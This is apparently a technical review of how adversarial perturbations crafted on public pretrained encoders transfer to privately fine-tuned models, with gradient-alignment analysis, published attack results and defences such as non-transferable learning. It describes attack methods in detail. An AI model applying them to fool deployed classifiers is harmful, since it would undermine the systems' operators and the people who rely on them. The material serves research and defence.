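# Non-transferable learning and gradient masking as defences against adversarial perturbations passed from pretrained to fine-tuned models

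## Adversarial perturbations and the pretrain-and-finetune pipeline

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, bounded in size, that an attacker designs to make a machine-learning model err. People usually don't notice the change in a photograph or recording, but the model gives the wrong label or transcribes words that nobody spoke. The simplest way to find a perturbation is to use the model's weights, the numbers set by training, which owners of deployed models often keep private. But many private models began as copies of a public model and were then fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrower task. An attacker can download the public model, and perturbations found using its weights often also fool the private models fine-tuned from it.

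Defenders can train models so that the public model's weaknesses do not carry over to the private ones, or they can hide the gradients that attackers use to find weaknesses.

### Finding a perturbation

Let $x$ be an input (a list of pixel values, say), $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the model's weights. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from $y$. Training changes $\theta$ to lower the loss. The attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and changes $x$ to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

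$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $S$ the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The usual choice for $S$ is every $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which means that no single coordinate of the input may move by more than $\epsilon$. This size bound stands in for "a person would not notice", and it is only a rough stand-in, since people do not perceive images one pixel at a time.

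The quickest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The input gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input coordinate increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every coordinate moves up or down by the full $\epsilon$, whichever increases the loss. Computing the gradient takes about as much computation as one training step.

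A linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, gives the simplest explanation of why such a crude step works. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the FGSM step shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so with $m = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.007$ the shift is about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically shift the sum by about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for this arithmetic to apply. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, they changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a simple classifier misclassified 99.9% of the images altered with a much larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25.

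FGSM buys its speed at a price: as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, it does not look for the smallest perturbation that would work. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the altered input after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. Under the $\epsilon$ bound, this means clipping each coordinate to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Attackers often run PGD several times from random starting points inside the bound and keep the most harmful result. Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the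 desired wrong label and steps in the direction that lowers the loss.

PGD searches for the perturbation that maximises the loss, but it isn't guaranteed to find it. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from ordinary networks and from adversarially trained ones, which are trained on perturbed inputs so that they learn to resist them. On a model whose gradients are flat or noisy, PGD can fail to find harmful perturbations that exist within the bound, which is why gradient masking can look like robustness.

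### What the attacker can see

Both formulas need the input gradient. A white-box attacker can compute it from the target's weights, but a black-box attacker has to craft the perturbation without it.

One black-box route is to query the target model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts query attacks by what the target returns. If it returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores respond to small changes in the input. If it returns only a final label, the attacker can search the boundary where the label changes for the point nearest to the original input. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

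In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts the perturbation on a surrogate, a different model to which the attacker has white-box access, and then submits the finished input to the target. Adversarial transfer occurs when that input succeeds against the target. The attacker may train the surrogate, perhaps on the target's answers, or download it. If the surrogate is downloaded, the target's operator sees nothing until the finished input arrives. Such attacks work on current commercial systems. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes perturbed images that misled closed production models, including Grok 4.2, after being optimised on a few public CLIP models, which match images with text. That attack did not depend on the targets being fine-tuned copies of the surrogates. When the target is a fine-tuned copy, the attacker starts with much more information about it.

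### How a public model becomes a private one

A provider trains a model on broad data (pretraining) and releases the weights. Fine-tuners download the weights and adapt them to their own tasks, because this takes far less data and computing than training from scratch. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) built a face recogniser for 65 people on the public VGG-Face model, using ten photographs per person, and it reached 93.47% accuracy. The same architecture with random starting weights did little better than guessing.

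The practice is now very common. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest public repository of models, reported that it held more than 2 million models by the end of 2025. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, reconstructed family trees of models on the site and found 146 descendants of one IBM language model over five generations. Popular models have far larger families. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August 2026 count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, while Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000. Counts of derivatives can include compressed copies as well as fine-tuned models, so they can overstate the number of fine-tunes. They also miss the private descendants that users keep on their own servers, which are the ones at issue here.

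Adaptation methods differ in how much of the public model they preserve. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. It starts from the public weights $\theta_0$ and ends at $\theta_0 + \Delta\theta$, where $\Delta\theta$ has as many entries as $\theta_0$.

A method that needs less compute is to freeze the encoder, the part of the network that turns an input into a representation (a list of numbers describing the input's features). The fine-tuner leaves the encoder's weights unchanged and trains only a new head, the final part of the network, which maps representations to the labels of the new task. When the head is a single linear layer, the method is called linear probing. The fine-tuner can also freeze only some of the layers. Wang, Yao and colleagues describe these methods by the number $K$ of early layers frozen, which ranges from all but the last layer down to $K = 0$, which is full fine-tuning.

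The remaining option is to freeze the public weights and add small trainable modules among them. The best-known version is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for language models. Take a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA replaces it with

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training touches only $A$ and $B$. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, a rank of 4 means training about 98,000 numbers in place of 151 million. Since $B$ starts at zero, the adapted model is at first identical to the public one and moves away from it only along the few directions that $BA$ allows. Before deployment the fine-tuner can add $BA$ into $W_0$, so that the finished model runs exactly as fast as the original.

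One expression covers all of these:

$$F(x) = g(f_{\theta_0 + \Delta\theta}(x))$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $g$ the head and $F$ the fine-tuned model. A frozen encoder has $\Delta\theta = 0$, LoRA restricts $\Delta\theta$ to low-rank changes, and full fine-tuning leaves it free. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) uses a similar decomposition for video models to analyse how $\Delta\theta$ and a new head turn the target's gradients away from those the attacker computes on the public model. The attacker has better information when the gradients turn less. With a frozen encoder, the attacker knows everything except the head. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this setting "quasi-white-box". Consistent with this, *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) reports that adaptation through small modules leaves models more vulnerable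 than full fine-tuning does.

### The threat model

In this threat model, the attacker has the pretrained model's architecture and weights, can compute its gradients with respect to the input, and can alter an input by up to $\epsilon$ before the fine-tuned model receives it. The attacker doesn't have the fine-tuned model's weights, gradients or training data. Wang, Yao and colleagues described this threat model in 2018, with the pretrained model as a white-box "Teacher" and the fine-tuned model as a black-box "Student".

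Published attacks differ slightly in what they assume the attacker has and what they count as success, which matters when comparing their results. Wang, Yao and colleagues first assume that the attacker knows which layers the fine-tuner froze, then relax this assumption and use a few queries to work out which public model a target came from. Zhou and colleagues distinguish attackers who also hold the pretraining data from those who have only the weights and must use unrelated images. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026), the attacker has no access to the downstream task, and an attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong answer the attacker wanted. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) attack models that read brain recordings. Their attacker cannot make queries but has a small set of labelled recordings for the same task. These recordings are a real advantage,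 so a low success rate for an attacker without them is weak evidence about an attacker who has them.

A public encoder has no output for the fine-tuner's task, so the attacker has no loss $L$ to maximise and must build a substitute. Wang, Yao and colleagues choose a target image $x_t$ and look for a perturbed input $x'$ that stays close to the original image while minimising the distance between $T_K(x')$ and $T_K(x_t)$, where $T_K(x)$ is the public model's internal representation of $x$ at layer $K$. Cong and colleagues average the encoder's representations of the labelled recordings in each class to get a prototype for that class. They use an input's similarity to each prototype as its score for the class, compute an ordinary classification loss from the scores and take one FGSM step. Before comparing representations, they rescale them so that variation between people or recording sessions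 does not obscure the differences between classes. Neither method trains a separate surrogate classifier.

Either the provider of the pretrained model or the fine-tuner can defend against these perturbations. The provider controls the pretraining data, the training objective and the public weights. Protection built in at this stage could cover every model fine-tuned from those weights, provided it survives fine-tuning, which the provider does not control. Zhou and colleagues and *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) describe a fine-tuner who has no say in pretraining and may not know what data was used, but who controls everything about the adaptation, including changes to the architecture. However, the fine-tuner cannot recall the public weights, so the attacker still has a surrogate regardless of any changes to the private model.

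### Two defences

The more ambitious defence aims for adversarial non-transfer, meaning that perturbations crafted on one model should not fool another. A provider might look for pretrained weights whose weak directions fade during fine-tuning, or a fine-tuner might train the private model away from the pretrained model's weaknesses. *TransferBreaker* (2026) takes the second approach for speech recognition. Its threat model includes an adaptive attacker who knows the defence, runs the same training procedure on other data and uses the result as a surrogate. That surrogate may share weak directions with the target, so the method adds adversarial training against the perturbations most likely to transfer. Non-transfer is a relation between two models, so a target can resist every perturbation crafted on its pretrained model and still be fooled by one crafted on a different model. *What Makes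 Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) makes the related point that a low transfer rate may reflect only a poor match between surrogate and target.

Gradient masking is any property of a model that makes its input gradients useless to an attacker without removing its adversarial perturbations. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) describes it as a way to keep attackers from the true gradients. FGSM and PGD then step in poor directions and fail, but an attacker who finds the perturbations some other way can still use them. NIST records that researchers got past several defences of this kind by substituting an approximate gradient for the masked one. An attacker who works on the public pretrained model never uses the private fine-tuned model's gradients, so masking them does not hinder the attack.

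### Two meanings of "non-transferable"

The literature uses "non-transferable" for two different properties. In the older use, accuracy must not transfer. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, train a model to perform well on an authorised domain and badly on others. Their example is a company that trains a recommendation system on data from adults and wants it to fail if someone uses it for teenagers. The main purpose is to protect the model as intellectual property, and the survey *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (2025) still lists proof of ownership and control over permitted uses among the applications of non-transferable learning. *SOPHON* (2024) adds the requirement that the model do badly in a restricted domain even after someone fine-tunes it for that domain.

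In the other use, adversarial weakness must not transfer, while accuracy should transfer as freely as possible. The name non-transferable learning (NTL) belongs to the first use, and adversarial non-transfer is a clearer name for this one. The fine-tuner is the adversary in *SOPHON* but the victim in adversarial transfer. Neither property implies the other, since a model trained by NTL could pass on all its adversarial weaknesses within the authorised domain, and a pretrained model that passes on none could still be useful for any task.

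## How fine-tuned models inherit adversarial weaknesses

A perturbation crafted on a public model also fools a private model fine-tuned from it when the two models' input gradients point in similar enough directions. Fine-tuning changes the gradient's direction, but often not enough to stop the attack, because perturbations at the usual size bounds are stronger than they need to be to fool the public model.

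### The condition for transfer

Let $L_T$ be the target's loss and $g_T = \nabla_x L_T$ its input gradient at the clean input $x$. For a small perturbation $\delta$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L_T(x + \delta) \approx L_T(x) + \delta \cdot g_T$$

The dot product $\delta \cdot g_T$, the sum over all coordinates of the change times the gradient, approximates the harm done to the target. An attacker who cannot compute $g_T$ uses the surrogate's gradient $g_S$ in its place, and the FGSM step $\delta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(g_S)$ then does harm of about

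$$\epsilon \sum_i \text{sign}(g_{S,i}) \, g_{T,i}$$

Perturbing a coordinate raises the target's loss if the two gradients have the same sign there and lowers it if the signs differ. A white-box attacker uses the target's own gradient, so the signs always match and the loss rises by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_{T,i}|$, the most that any perturbation within the bound can achieve to first order. If the bound instead limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, the transferred attack raises the loss by $\epsilon \|g_T\| \cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients, so $\cos\varphi$ is the fraction of the white-box increase that transfers.

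This condition depends only on the direction of the gradient, so the attacker's loss need not resemble the target's. An attacker without labels can use any substitute loss whose gradient points in roughly the same direction as the target's. The approximation gets worse as $\epsilon$ grows and the loss becomes less linear. In a multi-step attack, the gradients must also stay aligned along the whole path.

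A linear example shows how much alignment is enough. Take two models that each compute a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs and decide by its sign. Every weight is either $+0.1$ or $-0.1$, and $\epsilon = 0.03$. A white-box attacker moves each input by 0.03 in the harmful direction, which shifts the sum by 0.003 per input and 3.0 in total. Now suppose the attacker has only the surrogate, which has the same sign as the target on a share $p$ of the weights. The perturbation pushes the right way on $1000p$ inputs and the wrong way on the rest, so the target's sum shifts by

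$$0.003 \times [1000p - 1000(1-p)] = 3(2p - 1)$$

If the clean input lies 1.0 away from the target's decision boundary, the attack succeeds when the shift, $3(2p-1)$, exceeds 1, which means the fraction of matching signs, $p$, must exceed 2/3. When 60% of signs match, the shift is 0.6 and the attack fails, but at 80% the shift is 1.8 and the attack succeeds easily. Two unrelated models agree on about half their signs, so the shift is typically about 0.1 in either direction.

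In this example $2p - 1$ is also the cosine between the two gradients, so the attack succeeds with a cosine of just over one third. This is because a white-box attacker could have crossed the boundary with $\epsilon = 0.01$, and the attack was allowed three times that. In general, the alignment has to exceed the target's margin divided by the white-box shift. Because that shift depends on the bound, success rates measured at different bounds are not comparable. A provider who trained for low alignment and cut the cosine from 0.9 to 0.5 would not have stopped this attack. To stop it, fine-tuning would have to flip the signs of a third of the weights, moving each by more than its magnitude.

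### How fine-tuning turns the gradient

Deep networks are not linear, but the chain rule gives a similar account of them. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, worked with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a public model that outlines objects in images, and with models that others had fine-tuned from it. They treat the network as a chain of $m$ modules, so that its input gradient is a product of the modules' derivatives. Write $J_i$ for the matrix of derivatives of module $i$ in the public model, $E_i$ for what fine-tuning adds to that matrix, and $v$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the final output. Their Proposition 1 says that the update a white-box attacker would make differs from the update computed on the public model by

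$$v \left( \prod_{i=1}^{m} (J_i + E_i) - \prod_{i=1}^{m} J_i \right)$$

For two modules, the bracket expands to $E_2 J_1 + J_2 E_1 + E_2 E_1$. Every term contains at least one $E_i$, so the difference is zero if fine-tuning changes nothing and small if each $E_i$ is small.

The size of the difference depends on depth. If no $E_i$ is larger than a fraction $\eta$ of its $J_i$, the difference is at most $(1+\eta)^m - 1$ times the largest gradient that the public layers could produce. With $\eta$ at 1%, that factor is about 13% for 12 modules and 37% for 32. With $\eta$ at 5%, it is 80% for 12 modules. These are worst cases, in which the changes in every layer add up. Perturbations can still transfer when the difference is large. A deviation half as long as the public model's gradient leaves a cosine of at least 0.87, and one 94% as long leaves a cosine of at least one third, which was enough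 in the linear example.

Xia and colleagues are more pessimistic about the attacker's chances. They call the deviation great and describe the cosine between the two gradients as far below 1. Their formula also leaves out one source of difference, because it evaluates both products at the fine-tuned model's internal activations, which the attacker does not have. To make the perturbation robust to the unknown $E_i$, they add random noise during the attack. The noise is scaled to the public model's own layer-by-layer changes and stands in for the changes made by fine-tuning.

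In the frozen-encoder case, which *From Pretrain to Pain* adds, every $E_i$ is zero and only the new head turns the gradient.

### Attacking features without knowing the task

The attacker usually does not know what the new head does, or even how many labels it has. But the head receives nothing except the encoder's representation of the input, so a perturbation that badly distorts the representation is likely to upset whatever the head computes. Let $J$ now stand for the derivative of the whole public encoder, $E$ for the change that fine-tuning makes to it, and $W$ for the weights of a linear head. The fine-tuned model's scores then change by about

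$$W (J + E)\, \delta$$

The attacker picks $\delta$ to make $J\delta$, the change in the public representation, as large as possible. The attack fails if $E\delta$ happens to cancel that change, or if the head is insensitive to its direction.

Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, designed an attack that distorts the features fine-tuning changes least. They compared the weights of two ResNets (convolutional image networks) and a vision transformer before and after fine-tuning, and found that the lowest layers changed least. These layers detect edges and textures, which most image tasks need. The attack therefore searches for a single perturbation, usable on any image, that makes the first layers' outputs as large as possible. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a perturbation bound of 0.05, its strongest version produced average error rates over ten tasks of 95.30%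 on models fine-tuned from the transformer, and 77.80% and 72.20% on models fine-tuned from the two ResNets. These rates include images that the models misclassified even without the perturbation.

Success against the public model turned out to be a poor guide to success against its descendants. On the larger ResNet, an older universal attack fooled the pretrained model on about 95% of ImageNet images but its descendants on only 59% of theirs. A basic version of the attack on low layers managed 37% on ImageNet and 67% on the descendants. The older attack pushed images across ImageNet's decision boundaries, which fine-tuning discards along with the old head. (Ban and Dong explain the result by "gradient alignment", but they mean alignment between gradients for different images on a single model, and the term has a different sense here.)

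*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvEncoder, an attack that removed the need for the pretraining data. It trains a small generator network to output one perturbation that pushes the encoder's representations of perturbed images away from those of the clean ones and also alters the images' fine texture. Zhou, Hu and colleagues had noticed that fine-tuning moved the class boundaries, so a perturbed image that had left its class in the public encoder's feature space could be classified correctly again. AdvEncoder therefore pushes the representations further, to leave a margin for the boundaries to move, as in the linear example. Against encoders from fourteen pretraining methods, its average success rate ranged from 61% to 88% for encoders trained on the small CIFAR10 image set and from 67% to 83% for those trained on ImageNet.

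Later attacks compute a separate perturbation for each image. *Downstream Transfer Attack* lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed representations, averaged over the patches into which a vision transformer divides an image. It first attacks the lowest layer. If the similarity stays above 0.25, it attacks all the middle and upper layers together, picks the four whose representations changed most and attacks those again. The best layers to attack differed between pretraining methods. They were layers 1 to 3 in one encoder, 7 to 9 in another, and 11 and 12 in a third, so the rule of attacking low layers does not hold for every encoder. In the same experiments, Ban and Dong's perturbations produced an error rate of 94.74% on fully fine-tuned versions of the first encoder, but only 23.02% and 34.39% on those of the other two.

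### How much transfers

In the broadest study, *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 classifiers from 21 families of public encoders on four image datasets. They either updated all the weights or trained only a new head of one or three layers. To isolate what an attacker gains from knowing how the target was fine-tuned, they attacked each classifier using every other classifier from the same encoder as a surrogate, about 20,000 comparisons in all. Attackers lost the most when they didn't know whether the whole model or only the head had been trained. Not knowing the dataset hurt them second most, and not knowing the depth of the head made little difference.

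Another attack used no surrogate classifier. It ran PGD on the public encoder to reduce the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed representations. It had to start from a random point within the perturbation bound, because the similarity is at its maximum at the clean input and its gradient there is zero. It transferred better than almost all the attacks that used surrogate classifiers. In another test, an attacker with only the encoder's weights did at least as well, on average, as one who knew the full training recipe but had to work from different weights. Keeping the dataset and training recipe secret therefore gives a fine-tuner little protection if the attacker can identify the public encoder.

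Arakelyan and colleagues' claim that their attack beats strong black-box methods is much weaker, because the comparison attack had only 10 queries per image. They put the usual budget at between 1,000 and 100,000.

Xia and colleagues also tested tasks further from the pretraining data. One target was a medical version of SAM that outlines organs in CT scans, built by adapting the encoder with LoRA and retraining the part that draws the outlines. The Dice score is 100 when the predicted and true outlines coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. The model's mean score was 81.88 without an attack. A standard iterative attack on the public encoder, with a bound of 10 out of 255 brightness levels, lowered it to 40.83, and Xia and colleagues' full method lowered it to 5.22.

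The full method starts from a universal perturbation computed on 20,000 ordinary images, then adds noise that simulates fine-tuning. The universal starting point alone lowered the score only from 40.83 to 37.54, while the simulated noise alone lowered it to 6.34. So the gradient deviation was what had limited the standard attack on CT scans, and the attacker could overcome most of it without knowing anything about the actual fine-tuning. On a second task, finding camouflaged animals in photographs, the standard attack was almost as good as the full method. It cut a structural similarity score from 0.883 to 0.372, and the full method cut it to 0.360. Those photographs resemble SAM's training images, and perturbations moved the fine-tuned encoder's features nearly as far as the public one's.

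For video, *From Pretrain to Pain* attacked systems that find when an action starts and ends in a long recording, using the public video encoder VideoMAE as the surrogate and a perturbation bound of 8 out of 255. The attack is designed to move each frame's features away from the clean ones and make them easy to confuse with those of other frames. It also disrupts the continuity between neighbouring frames. AdaTAD, a detector with a fine-tuned version of VideoMAE, fell from a mean average precision of 53.17 (out of 100) to 3.05, compared with 14.17 under the best earlier attack. Three detectors built on frozen encoders fell from about 50 to below 1.

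The same attack did less damage to VideoLLaVA, in which the video encoder feeds a large language model that answers questions about the recording. It flipped an average of 42.10% of previously correct answers across 20 question types, ranging from 79% for telling similar actions apart to 20% for recognising a change of state. The language model may answer some questions from their wording or from general knowledge, which distorting the video does not affect.

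All of these attacks try to cause a wrong answer, but not a particular one. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* describes a way to cause a chosen answer. The attacker picks an image, such as one of a sheep, and trains a generator to perturb other images until the encoder gives them nearly the same representation. The private head then tends to give them the same label as the sheep. When the fine-tuner updated both the encoder and the head, average success rates for six pretraining methods ranged from 84% to 100%.

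Those figures come from small encoders pretrained on CIFAR10, and the paper gives no number for its size bound, so they are weak evidence about large modern encoders under a strict bound. They also cover only six of the ten encoders that the paper tests elsewhere, leaving out the most resistant ones. The fairest comparison is between the frozen and fine-tuned versions of the same encoder. For ReSSL, the weakest of the six cases, the attack success rate against the frozen encoder was 98.93% when the attacker trained the generator on CIFAR10 images, and full fine-tuning reduced it to 70.65%. For most of the others, fine-tuning barely changed the success rate. The paper suggests that this is because a well-trained encoder has nearly converged, so fine-tuning mostly trains the head.

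### Full fine-tuning and parameter-efficient tuning

*Downstream Transfer Attack*, which found adaptation through small modules riskier than full fine-tuning, tested LoRA and AdaptFormer (small trainable modules beside the frozen layers) on ten tasks and three pretrained transformers. Average success was 93.11% for full fine-tuning, 95.22% for LoRA and 95.32% for AdaptFormer. The ranking fits the argument from gradients, since both methods leave more of the public model in place, but the gap is only two points, and nearly all of it comes from one encoder:

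| Pretraining method | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg (labelled images) | 96.44% | 95.78% | 95.15% |
| MAE (filling in hidden patches) | 94.77% | 95.57% | 94.90% |
| DINO (matching views of unlabelled images) | 88.13% | 94.32% | 95.90% |

For AugReg the order is even reversed, partly because the attack is too strong to show a difference. The attack's success rate counts every error on the test set, including those the model makes on clean images. A model that guesses at random on a ten-label task is wrong 90% of the time, and once the error rate reaches that level, a more vulnerable model has little room to do worse.

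The methods differ more under weaker attacks. In the same tests, Ban and Dong's universal perturbations had average success rates of 50.72% against full fine-tuning, 63.22% against LoRA and 66.50% against AdaptFormer. The gap was largest for the DINO encoder adapted to read photographed house numbers, where the success rate was 5.38% after full fine-tuning and 87.40% after LoRA. The same pattern appears in the video study. A basic iterative attack left the frozen-encoder detectors with a precision of 7 or 8 and the fine-tuned AdaTAD with 21, while the stronger attack severely degraded all of them.

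So full fine-tuning does give some protection, mainly against attackers who use simple methods. Consistent with this, Arakelyan and colleagues found that full fine-tuning substantially weakened attacks that went through a surrogate classifier, but the attack on the encoder's own features worked regardless of the fine-tuning method. A surrogate classifier's gradients also reflect the changes its own fine-tuning made to its head and sometimes its encoder.

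### Inherited non-robust features

Small weight changes explain how weaknesses could survive fine-tuning, but not why the public model has them or why training on the new task fails to remove them. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2021) traces both to non-robust features. These are patterns in the input that look like noise to a person but help a model predict the label, and that a tiny perturbation can erase or reverse. Training only for accuracy does not penalise a model for using them, and neither does fine-tuning if they also help on the new task.

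One study compared models trained from scratch on seven datasets with models of the same architecture that were pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on those datasets. On CIFAR10, the two models were about equally accurate on clean images, at 95.54% and 95.44%. Under a white-box PGD attack with a very small bound, the model trained from scratch kept 57.33% accuracy and the fine-tuned one 1.34%. On an artificial dataset of printed letters, the model trained from scratch kept 99.92% under attack and the fine-tuned one 2.90%. On both datasets, pretraining did not improve accuracy on clean images and removed most of the resistance to small perturbations. The gap was much narrower on photographs of food, where the model trained from scratch kept 28.24% and the fine-tuned one 22.30%. With a bound four times as large, the accuracy of the CIFAR10 model trained from scratch also collapsed, to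 1.14%, so its robustness was limited to very small perturbations.

Those are white-box results, and fragile models need not share their weaknesses with anyone. The evidence for inheritance comes from three further experiments:

- Zhang and colleagues crafted universal perturbations on the pretrained model and applied them to both kinds of model. The accuracy of the fine-tuned models dropped clearly, while that of the models trained from scratch barely moved.
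- They took a universal perturbation crafted on the finished fine-tuned letter classifier and applied it to earlier versions saved during training. It worked almost from the first batches, before the model could have learned much from the letters.
- They compared internal representations and found that, on most datasets, the fine-tuned model was closer to the pretrained model than to the model trained from scratch on the same task.

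The perturbations also looked different. To make the scratch-trained classifier output "A", the perturbation had to contain something like the outline of an A. The one for the fine-tuned classifier looked like noise, but the classifier still labelled it "A" with full confidence when given the perturbation alone.

This account and the gradient condition describe the same thing at different levels. If two models rely on the same non-robust feature, both losses rise steeply in the direction that destroys it, so their gradients share that component. The feature may survive fine-tuning because the weights don't move far enough to remove it, or because it is useful. If the first were the only cause, longer fine-tuning should weaken the transfer. Ban and Dong saw the opposite when they fine-tuned one model on STL10, a set of ten kinds of object. After five epochs (passes through the training data),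 the model classified 55.02% of the perturbed images correctly. When it converged at epoch 19, its clean accuracy had risen by 1.63 points, but its accuracy on perturbed images had fallen to 28.96%. This favours usefulness as the explanation, though the result comes from a single model on an easy task close to ImageNet.

### Where transfer weakens

The distance between the pretraining data and the new task affects both how fragile a fine-tuned model is and how well attacks transfer to it from the public model. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were more fragile the further their task lay from ImageNet, but they measured this with each model's own gradients. Xia and colleagues found that standard attacks computed on the public model were much less effective on distant tasks such as CT scans. Both findings can be true, because a model adapted to a distant task may be very fragile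 along directions that the public model's gradient no longer points to. The clearest example of weak transfer is the house-number dataset, whose images look little like ImageNet photographs. Even the strong attack in *Downstream Transfer Attack* reached only 37.09% there on a fully fine-tuned DINO encoder, and Ban and Dong's perturbations reached 11.40% on the larger of their ResNets.

Larger models seem somewhat more resistant to these attacks. On four tasks with fully fine-tuned AugReg encoders, the success rate of the same strong attack fell from 93.07% for a small transformer to 75.25% for a large one. In Zhang and colleagues' white-box tests of convolutional networks, the average share of accuracy lost under attack similarly fell from 81% to 69% as the pretrained model grew from 43 to 477 megabytes. Both sets of models are very small by current standards, and neither study shows that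 the trend continues at larger sizes.

An attack can also be weaker if the attacker has unsuitable training images or an unsuitable surrogate encoder. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, the lowest success rate against a frozen encoder was 21.20%, for a generator trained on CIFAR10 images and used on a set of animal photographs. When the generator was trained on the animal photographs, the success rate against the same encoder rose to 91.19%. A surrogate with the right architecture can still be unsuitable if it was pretrained with a different method. Perturbations crafted on an encoder trained with SwAV succeeded 93% of the time against one trained with SimCLR but 4% of the time against one trained with VIbCReg, although all three had learned from the same images.

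The public pretrained model's robustness matters most in these experiments. When that model was an adversarially trained transformer, every attack in *Downstream Transfer Attack* had a success rate well below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% after LoRA.

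## Non-transferable learning in its original form

The provider also carries out non-transferable learning (NTL), which trains a model to have low accuracy outside an authorised domain. The authorised and forbidden domains usually contain the same classes in different styles, such as handwritten digits on plain and coloured backgrounds.

### The objective

Wang, Xu and colleagues split the network into a feature extractor $\Phi$, which corresponds to the encoder, and a classifier $\Omega$, which corresponds to the head. They compute two losses. $L_S$ is the average loss on the authorised (source) domain, and $L_A$ is the average loss on an auxiliary domain, which contains the data the model should get wrong. Their simplest objective is

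$$L^*_{ntl} = L_S - \min(\beta, \alpha \cdot L_A)$$

Training lowers this number by making the model classify authorised inputs correctly and auxiliary inputs incorrectly. The scaling factor $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the cap $\beta$ is 1.0. $L_A$ grows without limit as the model's probability for the correct label approaches zero, so without the cap, training could keep lowering the total by making wrong answers more confident, and neglect the authorised domain. Once $\alpha \cdot L_A$ passes $\beta$, the second term is constant and contributes no gradient, so further updates depend only on $L_S$.

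This version has a weakness. The classifier can learn to mislabel the auxiliary domain while the feature extractor still represents both domains in much the same way. Anyone with a few labelled examples could then restore the lost accuracy by retraining the classifier. The full objective therefore also pushes the two domains' features apart:

$$L_{ntl} = L_S - \min(\beta, \alpha \cdot L_A \cdot L_{dis})$$

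$$L_{dis} = \min(\beta', \alpha' \cdot \text{MMD}(\mathcal{P}_{x \sim \mathcal{P}_X^S}(\Phi(x)), \mathcal{P}_{x \sim \mathcal{P}_X^A}(\Phi(x)); exp))$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two sets of representations are. The similarity of two representations $z$ and $z'$ is $e^{-\|z - z'\|^2}$, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. MMD is the sum of the average similarities within each domain, minus twice the average similarity between the domains. Because the objective multiplies $L_A$ by $L_{dis}$, wrong answers improve it little unless the two domains' representations are also far apart.

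The inner cap $\beta'$, also 1.0, is meant to stop the feature distance from dominating the objective and disrupting convergence. It would never take effect with the formula as printed, because this MMD cannot exceed 2 and $\alpha'$ is 0.1. The implementation uses five kernels of different widths. If it adds their values, the maximum MMD is 10 and the scaled distance can just reach the cap. Either way, the outer cap does most of the limiting.

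The theoretical argument for the objective comes from information theory. Let $n$ be the domain an input comes from, $z$ its representation and $I$ the mutual information between two variables. Research on generalisation usually wants $z$ to reveal nothing about $n$, and NTL wants the opposite. Wang, Xu and colleagues prove that

$$I(z;x) - I(z;y|n) \ge I(z;n)$$

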